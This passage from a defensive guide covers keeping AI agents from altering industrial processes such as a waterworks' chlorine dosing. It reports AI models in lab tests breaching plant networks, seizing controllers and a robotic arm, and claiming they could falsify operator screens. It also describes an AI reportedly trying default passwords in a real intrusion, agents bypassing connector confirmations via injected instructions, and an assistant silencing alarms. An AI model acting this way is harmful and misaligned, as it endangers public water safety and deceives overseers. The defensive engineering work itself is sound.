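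Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design with neural networks controlling a balancing pendulum and a small rover. The network and the safety software ran on the same chip, with the network isolated from the safety software. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safety software ordered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. An operator then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. A plant should copy that rule, so that an agent doesn't regain control before someone has found out what went wrong. These were demonstrations on two small machines, for which staying upright and avoiding collisions define safety fairly well. The safe region of a chemical process would be much harder to define.

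*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that safety depends on the monitor and the simple controller both running correctly. This matters when a gateway is compromised, because an intruder who can alter the monitor or the simple controller defeats the design. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted Simplex to defend against attacks after the Stuxnet worm had shown that outsiders could reach industrial systems.

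### The safety instrumented system

The last automatic protection at a hazardous site is often the safety instrumented system. IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems in the process industries. A typical system has its own sensors, controller and shut-off valves.

Under the standard, engineers identify each hazardous event, decide how much they need to reduce its risk, and give the safety function a matching safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function that rarely has to act fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, fails a tenth as often. The standard also requires engineers to protect the safety function by separating it sufficiently from the ordinary control system, and to assess its security risks.

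Neither an agent nor its gateway should be able to write to this system or switch it off. Vyas and colleagues likewise keep their agents subordinate to the plant's safety layers.

A small waterworks may not have a full safety instrumented system, but it can apply the same principle. A second chlorine analyser could be wired to a relay that closes the outlet valve when the residual falls below 0.5 mg/L. The relay would work even if an intruder controlled the gateway, SCADA and the PLC. However, a faulty analyser could cut off the town's water.

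### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The attack predates LLM agents, but it shows that attackers can reach a safety system even when it is separate. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved through the office and plant networks and installed malware called Triton on the safety system's controllers. They used it in June and again in August. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

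Triton gave the attackers remote control of the safety controllers, which could have prevented a safe shutdown in an emergency. But bugs in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. The shutdown led investigators to the malware. The controllers' self-checks worked, but the plant was lucky, since malware with fewer bugs might not have triggered them.

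Two ordinary protections were missing. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites Dragos's finding that the controller's key switch was in the program position during the attack, and that the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network, against best practice. Turning the key back later would not have been enough, because a compromised controller accepted the attackers' commands whatever the key's position, according to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which analyzes the malware under another name.

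The safety system also had triple redundancy in case one part failed, as Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* reported, but the attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in the product. Redundancy does not protect against a flaw that every copy shares. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about systems that contain AI and suggests combining different algorithms or types of sensors.

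CISA warned that people could be hurt if attackers degraded both a process and its safety system in a plant with no further protection. The FBI advises owners to keep safety systems on isolated networks, use a one-way gateway for any data that other applications need, and display an alarm whenever a safety controller's key switch is in the program position. An agent that needs safety data should therefore receive it through a one-way link.

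### How much independence matters

Suppose a harmful command has to get past the gateway, the PLC's limits and a safety instrumented system, and each misses 1 harmful command in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same command is $0.01^3$, or 1 in 1,000,000. If they share a weakness, the chance is higher.

Suppose one account administers both the gateway and the PLC. An intruder who steals it can disable both, so in the worst case they always fail together and count as one layer. The chance that all three layers fail is then $0.01^2$, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher than if they failed independently.

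| Arrangement | Harmful commands that get through |
|---|---|
| All three layers fail independently | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The first two share 10% of their failures | About 1 in 92,500 |
| The first two always fail together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All three always fail together | 1 in 100 |

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. In the second row, a shared cause accounts for a tenth of the failures in each of two layers, so both miss a command with probability $0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.00108$. Multiplying by the safety system's failure probability of 0.01 gives about 1 in 92,500. The last row could describe a plant where all three layers rely on the same chlorine analyser and fail only when it does.

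The figure of 1 in 100 is generous for the PLC. IEC 61511 lets owners claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protection in the ordinary control system, or 1 miss in 10. With that figure for the PLC, three independent layers would miss 1 in 100,000.

The calculation also assumes that harmful commands are random, which may be reasonable for an agent's unintentional errors. An attacker looks for a command that every layer accepts, such as a setpoint slightly too low for that day's water, and can repeat it once it works. Separate accounts and networks don't block such a command if every layer has the same gap in its rules.

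An owner can look for shared weaknesses by listing the administrator, network, software, sensors and power supply that each layer depends on. Anything listed under two layers could cause both to fail at once.

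## Industrial equipment that cannot verify who sends a command

Keeping the equipment password in a vault restricts the agent only if the equipment checks that password. Many PLCs don't require a password for a setpoint change, so an agent with a network path to such a PLC could change the chlorine dose without any credential.

Most operational technology (OT) networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, a guide that CISA published in April 2026 with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State.

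### The fields of a Modbus write message

Modbus, one of the most widely used industrial protocols, dates from 1979. Suppose the SCADA server uses it to set the chlorine setpoint to 0.9 mg/L, and the PLC stores the setpoint in register 12 in hundredths. On an ordinary computer network, the command is 12 bytes long:

| Field | Bytes | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction number | 2 | 1 | Lets the sender match the reply to the request |
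| Protocol number | 2 | 0 | Always 0 for Modbus |
| Length | 2 | 6 | The number of bytes that follow |
| Unit number | 1 | 1 | The device that should act |
| Function code | 1 | 6 | "Write one register" |
| Register address | 2 | 12 | The chlorine setpoint |
| Value | 2 | 90 | 0.90 mg/L |

No field contains a name, a password or a signature. If the agent sent this command, its message could be identical in every byte to one from the SCADA server. The PLC confirms the write by sending the same fields back, so the reply doesn't identify the sender either.

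Each message carries a source address, and some PLCs and firewalls accept commands only from listed addresses. This blocks a machine that connects by mistake, but an address is weak proof of identity because an intruder on the same network may be able to take over the SCADA server's address. Address checks also can't distinguish between two programs on the same server.

A PLC's password may protect only its program. An engineer needs the password to load new code, but anyone who can reach the PLC can still write 10 to register 12 and cut the setpoint to 0.1, unless the PLC's own limits prevent it.

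Anderson's second condition for a reference monitor was that the system must always invoke it. When a PLC cannot verify who sends a command, only the network can enforce that condition, and one wrong firewall rule breaks it. An owner should therefore confirm that the agent's server has no route to the PLC. Inspecting the firewall is safer than probing the PLC because typical active scanning can knock an old device offline, as CISA warns.

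### Protocols that verify the sender

Authenticated versions of the main industrial protocols do exist. DNP3, a protocol common in electricity and water supply, has an option called Secure Authentication. The SCADA server and the PLC each hold the same secret key, and a change to the setpoint runs like this:

1. The server sends the command.
2. The PLC replies with a random number, called a challenge.
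3. The server calculates a short code from the challenge, the command and the key, and sends the code back.
4. The PLC does the same calculation and carries out the command only if the codes match.

An agent that reaches the PLC over the network can send the first message but can't answer the challenge without the key. Replaying a recorded exchange doesn't help, because the PLC sends a different challenge each time. With this check in place, withholding the key from the agent protects the pump even if the firewall fails.

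The other options mostly use certificates. IEC 62351 is a series of standards for securing power-grid protocols. Its methods include certificates for users and devices, along with permissions based on a person's role, according to Fries (2022), in slides for the equipment maker Siemens.

| Option | Where it applies | What it verifies | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPC UA security | Data exchange between products from different makers | Both programs, by certificate; the user, through a separate login | Owners can switch the protection off; each side needs a list of certificates to trust |
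| Modbus/TCP Security | Modbus on computer networks | Both ends, by certificate, which can also state the sender's role | Older PLCs don't support it |
| CIP Security | EtherNet/IP, common in factories | Both devices, by certificate or shared key; optionally the user | Both devices must support it |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Electricity and water networks | That the sender of a critical command holds the right key | Someone has to distribute and replace keys at remote sites |
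| IEC 62351 | Power-grid protocols | Users and devices | Some messages have deadlines of a few milliseconds |

A plant gets no benefit from its equipment's security features if they are turned off. OPC UA, for example, lets an owner choose no protection, signed messages, or messages that are both signed and encrypted, and it also permits anonymous users. A server set to no protection and anonymous access can accept a setpoint from anyone who connects, if the setpoint is writable.

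At the waterworks, the PLC would usually verify that a command came from the SCADA server, but not which operator or agent requested the change. That is enough if the SCADA server accepts changes only from operators and the gateway. But an intruder who controls the server can still send the PLC a correctly authenticated setpoint of 0.5.

### Why plants rarely use them

CISA examined the slow adoption of secure industrial protocols in *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*, published on 10 February 2026. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), CISA interviewed plant owners and operators and worked with equipment makers and standards bodies. MeriTalk reported that CISA said secure versions had been available for more than two decades. Some are newer, including the secure version of Modbus, which appeared in 2018.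 A PLC installed in 2015 predates it and, based on NIST's figures for equipment life, could stay in service until 2030.

Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports the main findings from operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component, and some vendors charge a licence fee on top. Operators found the costs of dividing up or monitoring the network easier to predict and justify.

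**Certificates.** Most of the operators found it hard to run the system that issues and renews certificates, and needed outside help. If the waterworks has 20 devices with two-year certificates and evenly spread expiry dates, one expires about every five weeks. If the staff forget to renew the dosing PLC's certificate, SCADA might lose contact with the PLC. The PLC would keep dosing to its last setpoint, but the operator could no longer see the residual or stop the pump from the screen. CISA also found that no single team is responsible for the whole job, because operators manage the devices and security staff manage the certificates.

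Some operators considered ignoring certificate expiry dates at first and enforcing them later. A PLC that accepts an expired certificate and raises an alarm still keeps out an agent that has no key, because the sender must hold the private key that matches the certificate. The owner does lose some protection against stolen old keys.

Operators feared that authentication would delay messages too much on devices with slow processors. Under IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, certain protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds. If a message takes 2 milliseconds to sign, 1 to cross the network and 2 to check, the total is 5 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit. A delay this short doesn't matter for a process as slow as chlorine dosing.

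**Bandwidth.** Suppose a waterworks polls 20 remote pumping stations in turn over a 1,200-bit-per-second radio link. A 12-byte request takes 0.08 seconds to send, so all 20 take 1.6 seconds. Adding a 64-byte signature to each request raises the total to about 10 seconds. Shorter authentication codes reduce the delay, but both ends must share a secret key.

Signing shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, while encryption hides the contents. Many operators confused the two. They assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, and worried that this would stop them from inspecting traffic to find faults. They could sign setpoint changes and leave them readable. CISA recommends signing broadly and encrypting only where necessary, for instance when a message contains a password.

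CISA reports that even equipment that supports secure protocols often runs with them disabled, to simplify integration or keep older devices working. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure says in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that many sites can't retrofit cryptography safely and will need monitoring and other layers of protection instead.

Interviews can help explain why operators hesitate, but they don't measure how many plants use each protocol or have configured it correctly. They do suggest where an owner should begin. CISA gives priority to remote-access paths and to uploads of firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. An owner adding an agent could also start with the link between the SCADA server and the dosing PLC, the only one that carries the agent's changes, which might mean upgrading two devices instead of 20.

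### Shared, default and embedded passwords

Even when equipment requires a password, many people may share it. CISA accepts that some plants have operators use a common privileged account, and some devices support only one. When the waterworks gateway logs in through such an account, the device records it under the same name as the night operator and a visiting contractor. The gateway can keep its own log, but the device can't block the contractor without also blocking the gateway.

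Shared passwords persist partly because changing one is risky. The password for a PLC may be stored on the SCADA server, an operator panel, the engineers' workstation and a contractor's laptop. If the owner changes it on the PLC but not on the panel, an operator may find out during an emergency that the panel no longer works. But if the owner doesn't change it, people who leave the company still know the password.

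A default password is the one the manufacturer sets, often the same for every unit and printed in the manual. At the end of 2025, attackers targeted wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. All the targeted systems used default usernames and passwords and had no multi-factor authentication, according to ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack*.

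A vault doesn't protect the PLC's password if the waterworks never changed it from the manufacturer's default. Even if the vault never releases the password to the agent, the agent may find it in a manual or have seen it in training. Claude tried default passwords in the Monterrey intrusion, but none worked.

Embedded passwords are harder to remove. A manufacturer may write one into a device's firmware, where the owner can't change it, or an integrator may put one in a script that moves data between systems. The owner can replace the script, but for the device the practical choices are to install a firmware update, if the manufacturer offers one, or to let only the gateway and the operators reach the login.

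CISA recommends vaults for storing and regularly changing privileged passwords. A vault that updates the PLC, SCADA server and panel at the same time removes much of the risk of changing a password. It can also help a plant move to individual accounts where the equipment supports them. Until then, CISA's guidance relies on physical controls and procedures for departing employees.

### Moving the check in front of the device

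The April guide applies zero trust, under which no machine gets access just for being inside the network. Approval of each request depends on the requester's identity, the circumstances and the risk, and designers assume that an intruder has already broken in. The agencies call the blanket use of office zero-trust methods in operational technology (OT) "neither reasonable nor feasible", because old equipment can't support them and plants can't tolerate the interruptions they would cause.

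When devices on older networks can't check identities, CISA and its partners strongly recommend using a jump host to add user authentication. The jump host should be the only entry point for remote access and require multi-factor authentication, even if the devices behind it can't. The PLC still accepts any valid command, but remote users must first log in to the jump host.

For communication between machines, the guide's preferred fallback is to wrap the old protocol in an encrypted, authenticated tunnel. At the waterworks, the owner could put a small proxy, a device that relays messages, directly in front of the dosing PLC:

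1. The SCADA server opens a TLS connection to the proxy, and each proves its identity with a certificate.
2. The server sends the ordinary 12-byte Modbus command through the connection.
3. The proxy decrypts the command and passes it to the PLC over a short cable.
4. The PLC carries out the command as it always has.

An agent elsewhere on the plant network can't complete the first step without the server's private key. The proxy could also allow writes only to register 12. The guide supports this kind of restriction, with read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC.

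The short cable between the proxy and the PLC is unprotected, so anyone who opens the cabinet and connects a laptop there can send any command. The cabinet therefore needs a lock, and the PLC must have no second network port or wireless connection that bypasses the proxy. Help Net Security notes that wrapping does not protect traffic outside the part of the network it covers.

A proxy can also fail. The guide treats emergency access as essential, so the operator should still be able to run the pump from its panel when the proxy is down. Signing older traffic but leaving it unencrypted has an advantage over full encryption, because the receiver can still read messages after a certificate expires, so operations need not stop. The owner has to decide which commands a device may accept when a certificate has expired, and a stop command is a better candidate than one that lowers the chlorine setpoint.

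The agencies also advise against directly connecting the systems that manage office and plant identities. If the gateway accepts agent tokens issued by the office login service, an intruder who takes over that service can create a token for any operator. A separate token service for the plant, with its own operator accounts, avoids this. The operator then has to log in again before asking the agent for a setpoint change, which is a minor inconvenience at a plant that makes a few changes a day.

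Temporary access should also be granted promptly, because an engineer who waits an hour for permission to fix a pump may keep an unofficial connection open for next time.

Where nothing can verify the sender, the guide suggests using timing to look for false messages. If the SCADA server normally polls the PLC once a second, messages that arrive twice as often may come from a second machine. A single false write could go unnoticed among the day's 86,400 polls, so the waterworks should also compare every write on the network with the SCADA and gateway logs. A write to register 12 with no matching entry should trigger an immediate alarm, although the PLC will already have carried it out.

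New equipment can eventually solve this problem. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buying guide from agencies in several countries, advises owners to choose manufacturers that prioritise a list of security features, beginning with control over changes to settings and program code. A plant that expects to use agents should specify authenticated writes in the purchase order and require the supplier, by contract, to deliver the equipment with them switched on.

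### The Booz Allen laboratory tests

In October 2026 the US contractor Booz Allen Hamilton reported tests of what AI models could do in a network with many of these weaknesses. It ran the tests in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, set up to resemble a manufacturing plant. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a network divided into layered zones, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm.

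Booz Allen used two advanced models, which it didn't name. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek press account, staff gave the models the network boundaries and general directions, but no source code or technical documents. The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting any vulnerability or doing anything that could have a physical effect.

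They reached all eight objectives the company had set. One run took just over 16 minutes from the first breach of the outer defences to actions in the control zone, according to Help Net Security. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it within minutes.

The models mostly used the equipment's own protocols and default passwords, which helps explain why they didn't need rare technical skill at the last step. An agent doesn't have to break into a controller that obeys any valid command, so withholding credentials from the agent on such a network would not have kept it away from the equipment.

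A model also found a SCADA gateway, a server that connects operators' screens to equipment. (This is different from a gateway that checks an agent's requests.) The server had live, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified, so anyone who controlled it could command all 14 without another password.

The model wrote that it could send commands to the controllers and at the same time "make the operator screens lie". It took over a control-room display in the test, but *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that the model only inferred it could produce false process readings, and that no real operator was deceived. If such readings are possible, a person who approves an agent's requests needs at least one instrument that doesn't depend on the SCADA server.

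Open sessions like these are hard to avoid because SCADA has to read from the PLCs constantly. Where the equipment supports separate accounts, an owner could keep a read-only session open and log in with write access only to make a change. Modbus has no accounts, so a proxy that limits which registers the server can write to would be more useful, as would a separate server for each part of the plant.

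Firewalls, network divisions and security software on computers delayed some of the models' actions, blocked others or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often changed their method or found another route, so a single barrier was more likely to delay an attempt than to end it.

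InfoCom reports that the models also became less visible to monitoring when they used native protocols and connections that the plant already trusted. Booz Allen recommends watching for changes to controllers and industrial operations, separating networks more strictly, reducing remote access and removing default or reused passwords.

Booz Allen calls the results preliminary. The company chose both the objectives and the network, and nobody else can repeat the tests without knowing which models it used. Eight successes show that the models could reach these objectives in that laboratory, but not how often they would succeed at a working plant with different equipment and mechanical safeguards.

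Human approval makes the 16 minutes harder to interpret. A real attacker wouldn't have to wait for approval, but the people giving it could have stopped a mistake that would have damaged equipment or alerted the plant's staff.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the findings. It promotes a product called Vellox Labs Guile as a defence against AI-powered attacks, and its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the company's security monitoring and the Chantilly laboratory. This is a reason to want independent tests, though CISA also describes the weaknesses the models used.

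A test by the security company Forescout found AI less capable at a harder task. Researchers used it to adapt an attack on one PLC to run their own code on another. The attack worked, but the AI needed substantial help from the researchers, and the final stage cost more than $500 in AI use. An attempt to go further left the PLC permanently unusable. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* quotes the researchers' conclusion that attackers would probably prefer easier alternatives.

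The two results are compatible because Forescout's researchers had to find and exploit a flaw in the PLC's software, while Booz Allen's models could mostly use functions that worked as designed. A plant owner who replaced default passwords and blocked unauthenticated writes would remove the easier route, leaving an attacker with a task closer to the one Forescout's researchers faced.

Attackers already cause physical damage, and AI has not been publicly shown to have helped them. Help Net Security reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing floods and loss of pressure, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

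Owners of equipment that can't identify who sent a command could still use the local-control setting that stopped the motor in Booz Allen's laboratory. They could leave it on for any motor that neither the agent nor a remote operator needs to start.

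## Connections that bypass the gateway

A gateway limits only the requests it receives. At the example waterworks, the dosing agent has no SCADA password and no network route to the PLC. But an engineer may use a different AI assistant on her laptop, the pump supplier may run a model in its cloud service, and a coding agent may have written part of the PLC's program. Any of these could change the chlorine dose without sending a request to the gateway.

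### Assistants inside an engineer's session

Suppose the engineer logs in at 8 a.m., passes the jump host's checks and opens SCADA in a window on her laptop. An AI assistant on the same laptop runs under her user account and can control the mouse. At 10 a.m. she asks it to get rid of the warnings covering her screen. It might close a few pop-ups from office software. It might also lower the low-chlorine alarm threshold in the SCADA window until the alarm stops. SCADA would accept the change because she has permission to make it, and would log it under her name.

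Cyolo's *AI Agents in OT* (2026) calls this "shadow AI access" and illustrates it with two invented cases. In one, an engineer asks an assistant to speed up his laptop, and the assistant deletes old production records from a shared drive that his remote session can reach. In the other, a technician loses her connection to an engineering system after an update. She removes the update on an assistant's advice, which also removes a security fix. Only the first case is about the assistant's access. In the second, the technician made the change herself, so restricting the assistant wouldn't have prevented it.

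An AI assistant can operate engineering software without controlling the mouse. *TIA-Portal MCP-Server* connects GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens PLCs. The server works with a copy of TIA Portal already running on the engineer's computer. In the sample requests, the user asks the assistant to open a project and export blocks of the PLC's program.

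Cyolo, which sells access-control software, recommends least privilege, role-based permissions, network segmentation and the ability to cut off a session when something looks wrong. These measures all reduce what an assistant can reach. But an engineer whose job includes setting alarm thresholds needs permission to change them, and a supervisor can't end a session fast enough to stop a single click.

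A better remedy is a separate computer. The engineer could do plant work on a machine that runs only approved programs, with no assistant among them, and keep the assistant on her office laptop. Opening SCADA through a remote window on the office laptop would undo the separation, because an assistant that controls the mouse can click inside that window too. The owner also has to check software that is already approved, because office products may come with AI features built in, as Cyolo points out.

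A waterworks that can't afford a second computer could run the assistant under a restricted user account, turn off its control of the screen, and have engineers close plant sessions when they finish. This is weaker than using a second computer because it relies on engineers remembering to close their sessions.

### Connectors that expose write commands

Developers have published MCP servers for many industrial products, and some include write commands. *Modbus MCP Server*, by kukapay, lists `write_register` and `write_coil` (a coil is a single on/off value). *mcp-snap7*, by daedalus, is for Siemens PLCs and lists `db_write`, which writes to the PLC's data, and `plc_stop`, which stops the PLC. Either server gives an agent the raw protocol access that a gateway's named operations are meant to replace. MCP's token rules help determine who may call a server, but they don't make its commands safe.

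Two connectors for Ignition, a widely used SCADA platform, show how much depends on default settings. One is the official module from Ignition's maker, Inductive Automation, which offers it for trial without support (*MCP Module Early Access*). The other, *ignition-mcp*, is an independent project by the developer jsgorana and has 184 downloads a week. Ignition stores each reading or setpoint as a "tag".

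| | Official module (early access) | *ignition-mcp* |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on installation | None; engineers write scripts that become tools | 43 |
| Writing | Depends on the scripts | Off by default |
| Tools available to the agent | In the sample settings, every tool in the chosen project | All 43, but those that make changes refuse to run while writing is off |
| Who can call them | In the sample settings, any authenticated caller | Anyone using the connector with its stored key |
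| Limit on which tags it can write | Depends on the scripts | An optional list, empty by default |
| Where the key sits | In a settings file for the agent's program | The same |

The official module's sample settings use an asterisk to expose every tool in a project. Inductive Automation intends the sample for testing, but people often copy samples into working systems. The company warns that the asterisk could fill the model's input with irrelevant tools ("context pollution") and explains how to list particular tools instead. A plant has a stronger reason to list them, because if an engineer later adds a script to the project that can write to any tag, the agent gains it without anyone changing its permissions.

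*ignition-mcp* has more safeguards, but the agent can get past several of them itself. A call that changes anything must include `confirm=true`, which the agent is supposed to add only after the user agrees. The connector has no way to verify that agreement. An agent that follows a false instruction in a contractor's report could add `confirm=true` without asking, and the only remaining check might be an approval prompt in the agent's program, which the user may have turned off.

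The setting that allows writing is in a file on the agent's computer, so an agent that can edit files there might turn it on. The quickstart guide also turns writing on, so that the assistant can install an extra component on the SCADA server. *ignition-mcp* needs this component to read live tag values, which Ignition's built-in interface doesn't provide. An owner who wanted only to read the chlorine residual could follow the guide and end up with an agent that can change the setpoint. The project also offers a manual installation, and advises users to use a non-production system first when trying any tool that can write.

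The SCADA server should therefore enforce the restriction itself by giving the connector a read-only account. This requires some configuration because Ignition tags are writable by default, as Inductive University's training lesson *Tag Permissions* demonstrates. The account must also be unable to import projects, because an imported Ignition project can contain scripts, which could write to the tag for the agent from the server. If the agent needs to write, the owner can remove the connector's write tools and have the agent send write requests to the gateway.

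Upgrades can change which tools an agent has. A post in the Inductive Automation forum thread *Ignition MCP Server* describes a plan for version 1.0 of the module to include the company's own tools automatically. An owner should compare the list of tools before and after each upgrade.

### AI in vendor equipment and cloud services

The dosing pump's supplier may have a cloud connection to the waterworks, which it uses to track running hours and diagnose faults. Suppose the supplier adds an AI optimiser to the cloud service. The optimiser analyses the pump's data and sends back a new maximum speed over the same connection, using a login that the owner created years ago for maintenance. Because the owner didn't install the optimiser, nobody registered it as an agent, gave it a token or moved its password to the vault.

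Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that manufacturers are already embedding AI in SCADA products and distributed control systems, which run large continuous plants such as refineries. It quotes Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, who expects little risk from embedded AI at plants that follow IEC 62443. Their zones and conduits permit only declared traffic, so the network would block an AI feature from communicating outside its zone.

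This works well against a new connection, such as an operator panel that starts contacting an AI service after an update. It doesn't stop the pump optimiser, whose commands travel over a connection the owner already permits. It also doesn't restrict a model that runs inside a controller, because that model can change the process without sending anything outside the zone.

The SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats to plants suggests that such connections are fairly common. According to Help Net Security, 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational deployments, 26% can write back and respondents were unsure about another 26%, so the true share with write access could be from 26% to 52% if the other answers were correct.

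Help Net Security gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions. "Data or commands" could include an AI system that stores a forecast for operators to read as well as one that changes a setpoint. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) announced a session to present the results, which the security company OPSWAT sponsored, according to GovEvents' *OPSWAT*. The figures are reasonable evidence that many owners don't know what their AI systems can change, but a poor basis for estimating how many plants are at risk.

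Hoffman found that no single party documents the combined path. In the pump's case, the maker can document that the pump accepts a new maximum speed from any account with write permission. The cloud host can document that its service relays messages in both directions. The AI supplier can document that its model calls whatever functions a customer connects. All three can be accurate without mentioning that the model can alter the town's chlorine.

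That ability comes from how someone combined the products: which account the connection uses, which functions are on, and what the pump does to the water. None of the three companies controls or can see all of this. Each can also change its own part, so a new cloud release could add write-back even if nothing at the waterworks changes.

The owner, or the contractor who connected the systems, has to document the path. They could start by asking each supplier which values its product can change, which account it uses, and whether an update could let it change more. The owner can then give the supplier a read-only account or send it data through a one-way link. If the optimiser is worth having, its recommendations can go to the gateway as requests. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before turning on any AI feature that can change values.

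Cutting a supplier off altogether is seldom practical. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a different SANS survey, which covered 696 practitioners. In it, 58% said their operations would be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10% said they could continue indefinitely. Blocking only the supplier's write access is a much smaller step, and fault diagnosis can often continue without write access.

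### AI-written control code

An agent that writes a PLC's program can change the process without ever connecting to the PLC. At the waterworks, one line of the program converts the analyser's current of 4 to 20 milliamps into a residual of 0 to 5 mg/L:

```text
residual := (current - 4.0) / 16.0 * 5.0;
```

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to tidy up the program. The agent finds a manual for a similar analyser with a range of 0 to 10 mg/L and changes the last number to 10.0. The engineer loads the new program, and every reading doubles. The PLC cuts the dose until the reading returns to 1.0 mg/L, at which point the water contains only 0.5 mg/L.

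The screen, the historian, the low-chlorine alarm and the gateway all use the PLC's figure of 1.0 mg/L. The real residual leaves no margin above WHO's minimums, and no chlorine reaches the district whose pipes consume 0.7 mg/L. The gateway has no setpoint change to refuse.

Vendors now sell tools for this kind of work. Siemens says its Eigen Engineering Agent writes control software, configures the system and refines its work until it meets set quality benchmarks. CODESYS, which makes PLC programming software, has an MCP server that lets a model edit the project the engineer has open, and the changes appear in the editor immediately. Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* says engineers review and approve every result before the company's assistant applies it. These are the vendors' own descriptions, not independent tests.

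Beckhoff also lets customers connect the assistant to their own maintenance and business systems. This could save engineers a lot of searching, but it also lets text written by outsiders reach the agent that writes the control code. A false instruction in a maintenance record might lead the agent to alter the program.

Some products let one agent do most of the work of programming a PLC. *T-IA Connect (Siemens TIA Portal)*, from feelautom, offers more than 120 tools for creating program blocks, compiling them, simulating them and loading them onto the controller. The GitHub Copilot quickstart in TechIndustryX's *Bring AI coding agents into TwinCAT engineering*, a plug-in for Beckhoff's software, includes the command `/allow-all on`, which lets Copilot use its tools without asking the user each time.

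Review, simulation and signing together can catch many bad changes before they reach the PLC.

**Review.** An engineer who didn't request the change should compare the old and new programs line by line. PLC programs are often diagrams, which are hard to compare. Gangdolf's *Siemens automation in mid-2026* (2026), a post on a personal website, reports that TIA Portal V21 can export diagrams and code as text, so reviewers can read the differences before the new program reaches a controller. Such a comparison would make the change from 5.0 to 10.0 obvious, but the reviewer would still have to check the analyser's label to know which number was right. The agent should make small changes, because reviewers are more likely to notice one changed number in a ten-line edit than in a rewritten program.

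Before loading the program, engineers can run it on a simulated PLC with known inputs. At 4 milliamps both versions of the line give a residual of 0, so a test at that point alone would pass. At 7.2 milliamps the correct residual is 1.0 but the altered program gives 2.0, which reveals the error. The tests should also cover faults such as a broken wire, which gives 0 milliamps. Either version converts that to a negative residual, and the PLC would keep raising the dose unless another part of the program caught the fault.

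The agent shouldn't write these tests. If it has the wrong range for the analyser, such as 0 to 10, it will build the same mistake into the simulated analyser, and the tests will pass. Similarly, when an agent refines its work until it meets a benchmark, the result can only be as good as the benchmark. An engineer should take the expected values from the instruments.

**Signing.** A digital signature prevents anyone from altering the program between approval and loading. The process could run like this:

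1. A computer that the agent can't access compiles the reviewed program. If the agent compiled it, the result might not match what the engineer read.
2. The engineer signs the compiled file with a key held in a hardware device.
3. The PLC checks the signature and rejects any file that lacks a valid one. If the PLC can't do this, the loading software checks instead.
4. Each night, a monitoring program compares the code on the PLC with the approved version and raises an alarm if they differ.

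A signature proves who approved the program, not that the program is correct. An engineer who missed the wrong number would still sign the program. Checking the signature in the loading software is also weaker than checking it in the PLC, because an attacker could skip the check by using different software.

The agent's computer should have no network route to the PLC, and the agent should have no tool for loading programs. Engineers then have to carry the approved file into the plant, often on a laptop or USB drive. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as a way in for attackers, up from 15% a year earlier. Help Net Security's account includes engineering laptops in this category. The signature check detects whether someone altered the file on the way.

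### Tracing every path to the equipment

An agent can also affect the plant through ordinary office data. Suppose a script in SCADA imports the pump schedule from an office database every night. An agent with permission to edit that database can start a pump, although nobody would describe it as having access to the plant. To find such paths, an owner can work backwards from the equipment:

1. List every value that can change the process or hide a change. This includes setpoints, alarm thresholds, the control loop's gains, scaling factors and the PLC's program.
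2. For each value, list every program, account and device that can write to it.
3. For each of those, list the files, databases, settings and people that supply its inputs.
4. Repeat the third step until the list reaches something an agent can change or there is nothing new to add.

The second step often reveals more than one way to reach the same value. In *Anonymous client write access*, a thread on Inductive Automation's forum, a user planned to control Modbus equipment from a Python program through Ignition's OPC UA server. A reply explains that the server exposes configured devices by default, and that another setting also exposes the tags engineers have created. Restricting only an agent's connector would leave that server open to any other program the agent could run, unless the server had its own restrictions.

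For the waterworks, part of the result might look like this:

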